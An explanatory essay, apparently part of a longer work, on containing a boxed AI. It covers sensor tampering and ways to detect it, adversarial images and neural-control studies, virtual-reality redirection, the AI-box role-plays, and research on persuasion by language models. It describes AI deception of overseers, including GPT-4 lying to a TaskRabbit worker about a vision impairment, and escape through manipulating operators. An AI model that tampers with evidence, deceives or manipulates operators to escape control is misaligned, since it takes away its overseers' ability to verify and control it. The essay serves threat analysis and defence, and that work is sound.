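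The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered keeping some sensors secret from the AI, but its *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that a capable AI might notice them or guess where its builders would have put them. A human simulator, meaning an AI that answers as a person would, could then predict those sensors' readings too and answer like a person who had seen everything. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but do not rely on them, calling their success "at best an empirical contingency". ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. A company with a weaker AI might reasonably settle for less, but it would have only an estimate of the risk rather than an upper limit on it.

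Physical inspection means looking at the thing itself instead of relying on the feed. It works best on things that are close by and easy to examine, such as a corridor that may be on fire. But if the operator has to open the door to look, that may be what the AI wanted, so someone already outside should do the inspection. The company can also decide in advance that people outside the room will deal with any fire, so that an invented emergency gives the operator no reason to act.

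The AI shouldn't design the inspection either. ARC points out that an experiment supposed to reveal tampering could carry out the tampering instead. Counting steps doesn't always tell the two apart, even though exposing existing tampering should be quicker than creating it from nothing. In ARC's example, an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering leaves a state that takes N steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, exposing it takes 10 steps. After 1,100 steps, exposing it takes 100, which is as long as it takes to tamper with an untouched room, so the step count would make the worst tampering look no more suspicious than none.

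In ARC's most extreme example, tiny machines have replaced everything in the room and can imitate the result of almost any test, including the sound and yolk when someone breaks an egg. A boxed AI would have to get people to build these machines, probably through a long series of recipes and orders. Inspectors would therefore do better to examine the early steps than to wait for the finished machines.

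Signing a recording lets viewers detect whether it was changed on its way to them. The camera holds a secret key and uses it to compute a short code from each file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and altering even one pixel makes the check fail. As long as the key stays secret and the mathematics is sound, an AI on another computer can't forge a recording that passes, however realistic its pictures are.

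The signature shows which camera made the file, but not what was in front of the lens. A signed recording of a fake diamond would pass the check. So would yesterday's recording of an empty corridor, unless the camera also signs the time or a fresh random number sent by the person checking. The check must run on a machine that the AI doesn't control, or the AI could display a false message that the signature is valid.

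The operator can use a second route to confirm things that no camera can show, such as whether a manager really gave an order. She must choose the route herself, using contact details she had before the AI gave her a reason to check. The person she reaches must have their own evidence. She must also wait for the answer before doing anything irreversible, which the Arup employee failed to do. If she phones a guard in the corridor, the AI would have to deceive him too, and any mismatch between the two stories might expose it.

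The guard will honestly confirm that there is a fire if he is in another building watching the same feed, or if he relies on a summary of security alerts that the AI wrote. The operator will then be more confident than before she called, although she has learned nothing new about the corridor.

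## Sights and sounds that act on the brain directly

An operator who suspects a falsified feed can phone someone with independent evidence, but a call doesn't help against a stimulus that acts directly on the brain, such as a flashing light that sets off a seizure.

The strongest claim about such effects is that the right pattern on a screen could make a person act without giving her any reason to. MIRI's list of reasons for pessimism comes close to this claim. One of its examples of a dangerous system is an AI "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" that has any two-way channel to people. Another item describes an AI that could "brain-level-persuade the operators". Neither passage explains how this would work.

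Nearly all the experiments measure what people perceive or how their neurons respond, although evidence for the claim could also come from what people believe or how they act.

### Effects that people already know about

If you stare at a bright red square for half a minute and then look at a white wall, you see a greenish afterimage of the square. The cells that respond most to red have become less sensitive, so white light produces an unbalanced signal. You see the afterimage even if you know what causes it, and it fades within seconds.

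In 1965 the psychologist Celeste McCollough reported that people who spend a few minutes looking at coloured stripes, one colour for vertical and another for horizontal, afterwards see faint tints in black-and-white stripes. Jones and Holding found in 1975 that this McCollough effect could last for nearly three months if nobody tested the person in the meantime. A few minutes at a screen can therefore change someone's vision for months, though the change affects only the apparent colour of stripes.

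Sound and vision can also combine to produce a false perception. When a film shows a face mouthing "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many people hear "da". Harry McGurk and John MacDonald described this in 1976, and viewers who know about the illusion still experience it. But when Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp tested 165 people in 2015, some never heard the false syllable and others always did.

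Seizures are the most powerful direct effect doctors have documented. On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of *Pokémon* that included a few seconds of flashing colours. Ambulances took about 685 children to hospital. Some had seizures, while others had headaches, nausea or dizziness, and most recovered quickly. More viewers reported symptoms after news programmes replayed the scene, though anxiety probably accounts for some of these later reports. Several million people had watched the episode, so fewer than one viewer in a thousand went to hospital.

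About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, which is more common in children and teenagers. Doctors understand the triggers well enough for broadcasters to have rules against them. British television has limited flashing images since the 1990s, Japanese broadcasters adopted guidelines after the *Pokémon* episode, and software can check a programme before broadcast. Designers can come fairly close to bounding this one effect. If the display hardware can't flash, an AI can't use flashing to cause a seizure, however intelligent it is. The company could also screen its operators for photosensitivity. These precautions only cover triggers that are already known.

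People have used flashing images as weapons. In 2016 a man sent a flashing animation to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written about his epilepsy, and Eichenwald had a seizure. The sender needed no advanced technology, but he had to know that Eichenwald was vulnerable.

A boxed AI would gain little by disabling the only person who can act for it, unless colleagues who rushed in to help her also did something that helped the AI, such as leaving the door open. A seizure is also a serious harm in itself, so a bound that covered only the AI's escape would omit a harm the company ought to prevent.

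### Changing what people see in a picture

Researchers can make an image-recognition network mistake a school bus for an ostrich by changing many pixels very slightly, which produces an adversarial image. Software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score for "ostrich", adjusts the pixels to raise that score, and repeats this many times. Nobody can run this calculation on a human brain, but adversarial images that fool several networks often fool another that the attacker has never had access to, so they might work on people too.

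Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred images much as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. Each photograph appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by random black-and-white patterns that cut short the brain's processing of it. Participants then chose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

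The participants made more mistakes when the alterations pushed the networks towards the wrong answer. Flipping the same alterations upside down before adding them caused fewer mistakes, so the alterations weren't simply making the photographs harder to see. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment, and puts the difference between the two kinds of alteration at 4 to 9 percentage points.

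In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the answer favoured by the alteration more often than chance. But Elsayed and colleagues found that their images generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with no time limit, each with nearly 400 people online. Participants saw two slightly different versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. At the smallest setting, no colour value differed from the original by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. At this setting, in the experiment where the two versions were altered towards different categories, people picked the version that matched the category 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent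 expected from guessing. A neural network not used to make the images picked it 85.3 percent of the time. Averaged over all the settings, people's bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points in two of the experiments and 3 to 5 in the third. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a picture showed, they made few errors even with the largest alterations.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, had already warned against drawing strong conclusions from forced choices. They found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and varied between people and between images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and the few answers available, and it fell almost to chance when they controlled for such factors. The later experiments partly answer this criticism, because people's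 choices between the same two versions of an image changed when the question did. But people showed only a slight preference when asked which omelette looked more like a cat, which is a much weaker effect than seeing a cat.

Alterations designed with a different kind of network had a much larger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained on adversarial images until small alterations no longer fooled them. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

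Alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on these people. With alterations of the same overall size designed with one of the more robust networks, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Showing the pictures for as long as 0.8 seconds made little difference. The method also worked 55 percent of the time on photographs from social media.

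The limit on these alterations was looser than in the experiments with omelettes. Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Each picture had 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, and the limit was 30. Spread evenly, this allows a change of

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

in each value, or about 20 on the scale of 0 to 255. That is ten times the smallest alteration Veerabadran and colleagues used and slightly more than their largest, 16.

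A change of this size can draw parts of one animal onto another. Someone who calls an altered dog a frog may be correctly reporting frog-like features. In that case, the network has redrawn the dog efficiently and hasn't exposed a fault in human vision. The efficiency is still remarkable, because blending a photograph of the target animal into the image, within the same limit, had no effect.

### Driving chosen parts of the brain

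A stimulus could also change a person's brain activity without having any effect she notices. Some researchers now design images to excite chosen brain regions and test them with functional MRI, which measures blood-flow changes that accompany neural activity. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports responses to images designed for five regions. In one person, three regions responded significantly more to images designed for them than to images designed for other regions. In a second person, only one did. The images for face-selective regions contained facial features, and those for scene-selective regions looked like scenes, so ordinary photographs might have much the same effect.

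Other researchers are tailoring images to individual viewers. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Sabuncu and Kuceyeski, 2025) uses a model of one person's brain to generate images intended to produce a chosen pattern of activity. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a system that adjusts images in response to the viewer's EEG, a recording from electrodes on the scalp.

Words can have large effects too. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues recorded the brain activity of five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They used these recordings to build a model that predicted how strongly a sentence would activate the brain's language areas, based on the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early language model. They then searched about 1.8 million existing sentences for those with the highest and lowest predictions.

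In three new people, the sentences chosen to raise activity produced a response 85.7 percent higher than ordinary sentences did, and those chosen to lower it produced one 97.5 percent lower. When the researchers grouped sentences of the same kind together and tested four more people, the differences shrank to 12.9 percent and 56.6 percent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how the sentences are presented, but the effect appeared in people whose brain data had not been used to build the model.

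The sentences are harmless. "We were sitting on the couch" lowers activity in the brain's language areas, and "Turin loves me not, nor will" raises it. Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depends largely on how surprising and well formed a sentence is. The language areas apparently work harder on odd sentences. The experiment measured this effort and didn't test whether the sentences changed anyone's beliefs.

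The most precise control comes from experiments on monkeys with electrodes in their brains. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network to design images that pushed chosen sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. A site is a spot where an electrode picks up activity from one or more neurons. They could also control the sites in a group somewhat independently of one another, though not perfectly.

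Those images were synthetic patterns. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, got similar control by making nearly invisible changes to ordinary photographs. They worked with three macaques and targeted the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. An experiment took two days:

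1. On the first day, the monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs while electrodes recorded its neurons.
2. Overnight, the researchers fitted a neural network to the responses of about ten sites and used it to alter a new set of photographs.
3. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered photographs in random order, usually about 40 times each.

One site fired 54 to 294 times a second in response to the original photographs. When the researchers targeted it, its average rate rose to 514. The rates of two other example sites rose to roughly the top of their normal range. Neighbouring sites usually changed little. In more general tests, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects for single pictures and 4.9 times when averaged over many pictures. The researchers also wrote the MIT logo into the monkeys' neural activity, one column at a time.

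Gaziv and colleagues suggest that such images might one day affect areas connected to the visual system, such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, without changing what a person sees. They call this speculative, and they didn't measure what the monkeys perceived or did. The changes to the images are nearly invisible, which can also be evidence that they aren't dangerous. If a large change in neural activity doesn't alter perception, the rest of the brain may be ignoring it.

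### Predicting the response to film and speech

If an operator isn't wearing electrodes, an AI would need to predict her brain's response from what it shows her. *TRIBE* (2025) describes a model that predicts activity across the whole brain from the video, audio and text of what a person watches. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.22 using text alone, 0.24 using audio alone, 0.25 using video alone and 0.30 using text and video together. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the measurements, although some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. Using all three sources helped most in brain areas that combine information, including the prefrontal cortex.

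These models give no evidence that a text-only channel avoids the parts of the brain involved in judgement. *NeuroWorld* (2026) compares models that each use only one of text, audio or video. Text gave the best predictions in 104 regions, 85 of which belong to two networks associated with activities such as remembering, thinking about other people and deliberate control. This doesn't mean that text influences those regions more than video does, since a model can predict a weak response well. A boxed AI would also need to work backwards from a chosen response to find something that would produce it in the person it communicates with.

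### Steering people in virtual reality

The best evidence that a misleading image can change what someone's body does comes from virtual reality. To let people explore large virtual spaces inside small rooms, designers make the headset's picture turn slightly more or less than the wearer does. The wearer corrects her path without noticing and walks somewhere different from where she thinks she is going.

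Steinicke and colleagues measured the limits of this method in 2010. People did not reliably notice a mismatch until they physically turned about 49 percent more or 20 percent less than the turn they saw. They could also walk along a circle with a radius of 22 metres while believing they were going straight. Over a five-metre walk, that would move someone sideways by about 5² / (2 × 22) metres, or 57 centimetres.

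In 2019, Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy turned this kind of manipulation into an attack they called the "human joystick". They gradually shifted the virtual surroundings to move people, without their knowledge, to a chosen place in the real room. An attacker could use this to make someone walk into a wall or fall down the stairs.

The method partly relies on a falsified feed, because the wearer sees a room that isn't where it appears to be. But it mostly bypasses her beliefs and acts on the automatic processes that keep her balanced and on course. It changes where she ends up but not her decision to walk. It needs a headset that replaces her whole view, so it wouldn't work on an operator at an ordinary monitor, who can still see the surrounding room.

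### From a changed perception to an opened door

It is broadly true that machines can already find images that change what people see and images that control neurons deep in the visual system, and that behaviour also comes from neurons. But several steps are missing between these premises and the conclusion that a much better machine could find an image that made the operator open the door.

The AI would also need an image that works on its particular operator, which is one of the missing steps. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) notes that brain responses vary so much that researchers usually train a separate model for each person, task and brain area. Gaziv and colleagues don't know which of their altered animal images work on everyone and which depend on the viewer. An AI might learn some of these differences by watching how the operator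 responds. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images that people see differently, and reports that limited data on people's choices was enough to fit a network to individual differences.

The AI would also need some way to measure its progress. The monkeys' electrodes recorded the targeted neurons directly, across more than 20,000 presentations in the first day. They also kept their eyes on a dot and received water as a reward. The operator moves her eyes several times a second and can look away. A camera would show where she was looking but not what her neurons were doing. If the AI had to rely on her choices, it would need a great many of them. To distinguish a 52 percent success rate from guessing, with a 95 percent margin of error of 2 points, it would need about 2,400 choices:

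(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

The AI could avoid this work by using effects common to nearly everyone. The altered animal pictures of 2023 were designed without any data from human viewers, and the sentences that Tuckute and colleagues selected worked in new participants. But effects that depend only on what people have in common are also the easiest for researchers to find, and filter out, by testing volunteers.

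Timing is another difficulty. Most of the altered pictures were shown for less than a second, and the researchers recorded monkey neurons between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared. An operator needs several seconds to stand up, cross the room and open a door, and she has many chances to stop. To make her do this, a brief effect would have to start something that continued by itself. The McCollough effect shows that a lasting change is possible, but that change is only a faint tint.

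The largest gap is the lack of evidence that a sight or sound can directly trigger an act as specific as opening a door. A sudden bang makes people jump, and film of a lurching horizon can make them sick. These responses are dependable because they are built in, and opening a door is not a built-in response. In a more striking example from animals, the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks peck more eagerly at a thin red stick with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. But the stick exaggerates a signal that chicks already respond to by pecking. Nobody has found a picture that makes a gull do something it has no tendency to do.

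To open the door, the operator uses her knowledge of what a door is, where this one is and how the handle works. A stimulus would have to set off that whole plan while suppressing her reasons against it. The monkey experiments controlled about ten sites at a time in an object-recognition area with roughly 10 million neurons.

Her attitude would be an easier target. An image that made the AI's avatar look slightly more trustworthy could influence a decision she was already considering. Elsayed and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018, using the example of a politician's photograph, and Veerabadran and colleagues still described it as an open question in 2023. The 2023 paper cites research on priming, in which unnoticed cues supposedly influence later thoughts and actions, but that research is weak support. In one famous experiment, students walked more slowly after reading words associated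 with old age. When Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing, they found the effect only when they led the experimenters to expect it.

### How much weight to give to modest experiments

Defenders of the claim can reply that these results only show what a few small teams have found so far, with little effort by the standards of a superintelligence. Gaziv and colleagues could produce a hundred altered animal images in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Tuckute and colleagues used a language model released in 2019, mostly to select sentences that people had already written. An AI could search far more widely and with much better models of the brain.

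The altered animals support this reply. Many researchers had assumed that people were insensitive to image changes of that size, and alterations designed with ordinary networks seemed to confirm it. Alterations designed with a more suitable network raised the disruption from almost nothing to about 90 percent, with no change in the viewers. A safety limit based on the earlier networks would have been badly wrong, much as a chess handicap based on Stockfish would have been. Gaziv and colleagues call their results lower bounds because their networks are still imperfect models of human vision.

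The McCollough effect also suggests that people can overlook strange facts about their own brains. Striped cloth has existed for thousands of years, and anyone with two suitable pieces could have discovered the effect. As far as we know, nobody reported it until 1965.

The reply is weaker for behaviour than for perception. Better tools made an existing perceptual effect much larger, but there is no small effect of the required kind on behaviour to enlarge. Advertisers, film-makers and armies have also had strong reasons to look for images that make people act, and billions of people to test them on, but what they found works mainly through attention, emotion and habit. This is only moderate evidence against such an effect, because they searched by trial and error among images that people could think of. Still, an image that made a healthy adult carry out an unfamiliar sequence of actions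 against her wishes would be a new kind of effect. A superintelligence seems unlikely to discover one, though nobody can justify a precise probability.

Designers can reduce the risk without settling the matter, because nearly all of these effects require control over the stimulus's physical form. If an AI can only choose letters, and separate hardware displays them slowly in a fixed font at a fixed brightness, the AI can't alter individual pixels, flash the screen or dub one syllable over another. It could still choose sentences like those Tuckute and colleagues tested, whose effect depends on the words, and it could still try to persuade the operator.

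## Persuasion in conversation, and the AI-box role-plays

An AI that can send its operator only plain text in a fixed font can still try to talk her into something.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Manipulation is the narrower practice of influencing someone by misleading her or exploiting a weakness, instead of giving her reasons that she could examine and accept. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to *Among Them* (2025), which describes a tool for measuring persuasion by language models, the Act prohibits AI that uses purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and their ability to make an informed decision.

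Limits on the communication channel must also cover honest persuasion. An AI that wanted more computing power might get it by designing an excellent battery and truthfully explaining that it could design better ones on a larger machine.

### A ladder of persuasive power

One sceptic on LessWrong sorts the persuasive power an AI might have into levels:

| Level | What the AI could get people to do |
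| --- | --- |
| 1. Subhuman | Less than a reasonably good salesman could |
| 2. Ordinary human | As much as the best salesman at a local car dealership, or a friend who badly wants something |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a cause they would not have chosen |
| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | The same, for a great many people at once, with a message fitted to each |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
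| 5. Arbitrary control | Anything their bodies can do |

The sceptic thinks AI has already reached level 1 and would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible. One of the sceptic's reasons is that history's great persuaders owed much to their circumstances. Rasputin had influence over the Russian royal couple largely because the Tsarina believed he could heal her son, and other people at court saw what he was doing and murdered him. Hypnotists also depend on having suggestible subjects, and even those subjects won't do just anything. Selling a car to someone who doesn't want one may be close to impossible, even for a salesman who does very well with willing buyers.

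These arguments are strong against level 5, which the experiments on brains and images also did not support. They are weaker against level 4b because they are based on what human persuaders have achieved.

The evidence doesn't support the sceptic's further claim that people will resist an AI because they know what it is. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four, yet those who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they had debated a person. This is only a correlation, and people may find it easier to concede to a machine or may take a good argument as a sign that their opponent is one. An AI can also hide what it is from strangers. UC San Diego's *AI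 can seem more human than real humans* reports that models can pass as human in conversations of five or 15 minutes.

### One useful act

Bryan Caplan claimed that no ten words could make him kill himself. This is an extreme case, because almost nobody wants to perform that act and ten words allow almost no time to argue for it. But the operator in the locked room might read 5,000 words a day, or more than a million in a year, and the AI could ask for something she is quite willing to do.

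*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a gatekeeper called Alice to argue that a boxed AI can act through the person it talks to. Alice is the only person the AI may talk to, and because her employers hope to get new technology through her, she will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. At that point the AI has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" Yudkowsky and Soares also think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

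A well-known test of GPT-4 shows that what an AI needs from a person can be quite ordinary. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that human researchers gave the model a great deal of help, including the prompt that led it to use TaskRabbit. The press had nonetheless taken the test as a sign that AI could recruit people by itself. The worker had no reason to refuse, since he solved puzzles for money and no one had told him to guard anything.

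How hard it is for the AI to persuade someone therefore depends on whether the act breaks a rule. Alice already expects to email recipes to the laboratory, so the AI would need no more than a salesman's skill to get her to send one. Persuading her to connect the computer to a network after she has promised never to do so could take much more skill. Yudkowsky designed a role-play to test this harder case.

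### The rules and results of the AI-box games

In 2002 some people told Yudkowsky that they could always say no to a boxed AI. He offered to play the AI himself in a private online chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper. He wrote down a full set of rules after the first two games:

- The players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to stay engaged throughout.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Getting the gatekeeper to type the words by a trick doesn't count.
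- The AI player may lie but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, such as a bribe.
- The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including refusing without a reason and dropping out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the game, such as whether a cancer cure works.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He would have had to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they had kept him in. According to his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he won both games. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. (The book's companion page mentions a game in which the gatekeeper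 risked $20 and Yudkowsky risked nothing. These stakes don't match his 2002 account.)

He has given almost no detail about how he won. He says he used no clever trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way."

Other people have had mixed results. A player called Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in 2013, then beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and had three wins and three losses by the end of the year. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he recommends preparing a script, keeping up the pace and appealing to emotions. He says that the gatekeeper should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly. SoundLogic had wanted to play partly out of curiosity, because he couldn't imagine an argument that would work on him. Afterwards he decided that he had been wrong to release the AI. He described the experience as a "phase" that lasted a while,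 which would be long enough for a real AI to escape.

The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had thought losing was impossible, but gave in to a housemate after about four hours. In *Gatekeeper Victory*, the AI player threatened to send line after line of the most disgusting text on the internet until the gatekeeper gave in. The gatekeeper typed "Acknowledged" and waited. The threat was a bluff, and the AI player eventually gave up.

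### What the games can show

Secrecy makes all these results hard to judge. Yudkowsky wanted it because people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for that argument, even though the AI player would have used a different one on them. After *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gave an account of a game, one reader did reply that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did. But without a transcript, nobody else can rule out that a gatekeeper was bribed, or gave in because he wanted the public to worry about AI. A third person partially checked Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic by reading the logs and confirming that both players had followed the rules.

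The published games are also a poor sample. The gatekeeper who lost to a housemate wrote an account of the game, and one of its readers, who had once won as gatekeeper, wondered how many others had won and never reported it. Unreported wins could badly distort the record. Suppose people play 200 games and the AI player wins 5 percent of them. If players report all ten of the AI's wins but only one in ten of the gatekeepers' 190 wins, the published record will show 10 AI wins and 19 losses, and the AI will seem to win about a third of the time.

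The players are also self-selected. Yudkowsky would play only people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them. This makes a win more impressive, but people who volunteer for two hours of argument with a stranger may be unusually curious, or unusually willing to follow an argument to any conclusion. People who would make good operators might hate the game and so not volunteer.

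Every gatekeeper also knew that a person was playing the AI and that releasing it would harm nobody. The gatekeeper who lost the first of Yudkowsky's three high-stakes games later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky lost the next two games, which fits this view. Another reader replied that large bets make the game less realistic. A real gatekeeper might become convinced that releasing the AI was right, but a player with $5,000 at stake has a reason to refuse whatever he believes.

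Some of the rules help the AI player, who faces one gatekeeper with no colleagues and can declare that his own cancer cure works. A reader of *Gatekeeper Victory* noted that if an AI threatened a real gatekeeper with disgusting text, the gatekeeper would turn away and have it shut down. Other rules help the gatekeeper. The AI player has only two hours and human abilities, and he can't offer anything real. He also gets no credit for persuading the gatekeeper to do something useful to the AI short of releasing it. In *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost despite obtaining the medical databases of 500 hospitals, constant video from people's phones and permission to release tiny robots into the atmosphere, though a company would not think its box had worked if a real AI obtained these things.

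Sceptics point out that prisoners and guards are in a similar position every day, with real stakes, and that prisoners seldom talk their way out. This is better evidence about human persuaders than a handful of role-plays between hobbyists. But prisoners can also get help escaping without persuading anyone to let them out. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, after months of friendly contact with Joyce Mitchell, who supervised its tailoring workshop. She hid tools in frozen meat, which an officer carried to their cells. He said he didn't know what was inside.

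Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the reports are honest, they show that a few hours of text from another person can change the mind of someone who has firmly decided to refuse. They don't show how often this would happen to a trained operator.

### Language models as the persuader

Some people have repeated the role-play with language models. In one version, copies of Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, play both parts. This tests how one model responds to another, so it provides little evidence about how people would respond.

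Liu and colleagues ran a quiz that comes closer, because the people a model tried to persuade had money at stake. They recruited 1,242 people, 888 of whom answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person who earned money for each success.

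People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right. This fell to 62.4 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1 percent when Claude did, a drop about twice as large. Claude's advantage may have come partly from sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the human persuaders had, though it was not significantly more persuasive overall.

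The effect weakened as people gained experience. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this gap shrank by about a point with each question, which leaves roughly 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6). People who resisted a human persuader in the same way did not become more suspicious.

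This is encouraging for an operator who can check what the AI tells her. But the researchers made Claude argue for wrong answers about half the time, which let people notice that it was unreliable. When it argued for right answers, people followed it 88.6 percent of the time. An AI that planned ahead could give sound advice about batteries for a year, then make one false claim when it mattered.

### How far opinions move

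Political opinions have no answer key, and researchers have tested AI on them far more. Salvi and colleagues arranged 600 ten-minute debates among 900 participants. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. For people who debated GPT-4 with this information, the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2 percent higher than for people who debated a human without it. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 26 to 161 percent. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

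1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

When GPT-4 and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 percent of the time. Its advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (September 2026) for a calculation error. GPT-4 with personal details was still significantly more persuasive than the human opponents, but not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without those details (P = 0.07). Many readers took the original result to mean that personal details make an AI much more persuasive.

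*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger study, also found that personal details add little to persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Having information about the participant made a model 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. However, the models had only a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and some demographic facts, which is far less than an AI would have about an operator it had talked to every day for a year.

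Models told to supply information and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An operator who asks for evidence may therefore get the kind of message most likely to persuade her, and it may contain more errors.

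Larger models were also more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. At that rate, a millionfold increase would add fewer than 10 points, but the trend is a poor guide to how persuasive an AI could become. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by about 3 points, roughly what the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation, because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stage. The participants were also strangers who chatted for nine minutes on average, and none of the models was a superintelligence.

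Newer models have outperformed professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. AI was also more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. In short conversations about opinions, AI seems to have passed level 2 of the sceptic's ladder, the level of the best local salesman, by mid-2026.

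### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two trials in which models persuaded people to act. The trials measured behaviour because a person can change her answer on a survey without doing anything about it. After a short conversation with a model, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the first trial, they could also donate part of their payment, or click a button repeatedly to earn an organisation three pence a click, up to £3.

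Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed the canvassing firm at raising real donations for charity. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) likewise reports that language models did better than people in appeals for donations, though it tested only an easy, everyday kind of giving.

The arguments that change people's opinions are not always the ones that get them to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier work finding that the two effects can be unrelated and that conversations packed with facts did less to produce political action. For the donation trial, the researchers had Claude explain what each gift would achieve. A developer who measures only changes in opinion could misjudge how well an AI can get people to act.

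All of these actions were legal and required little sacrifice, and most people would be glad to have done them. Clicking a hundred times for charity is very different from breaking a safety rule when doing so could get the operator fired. No ethical trial could ask people to do real harm, so the evidence is weakest for harmful requests, which are the ones a boxed AI's operators most need to refuse.

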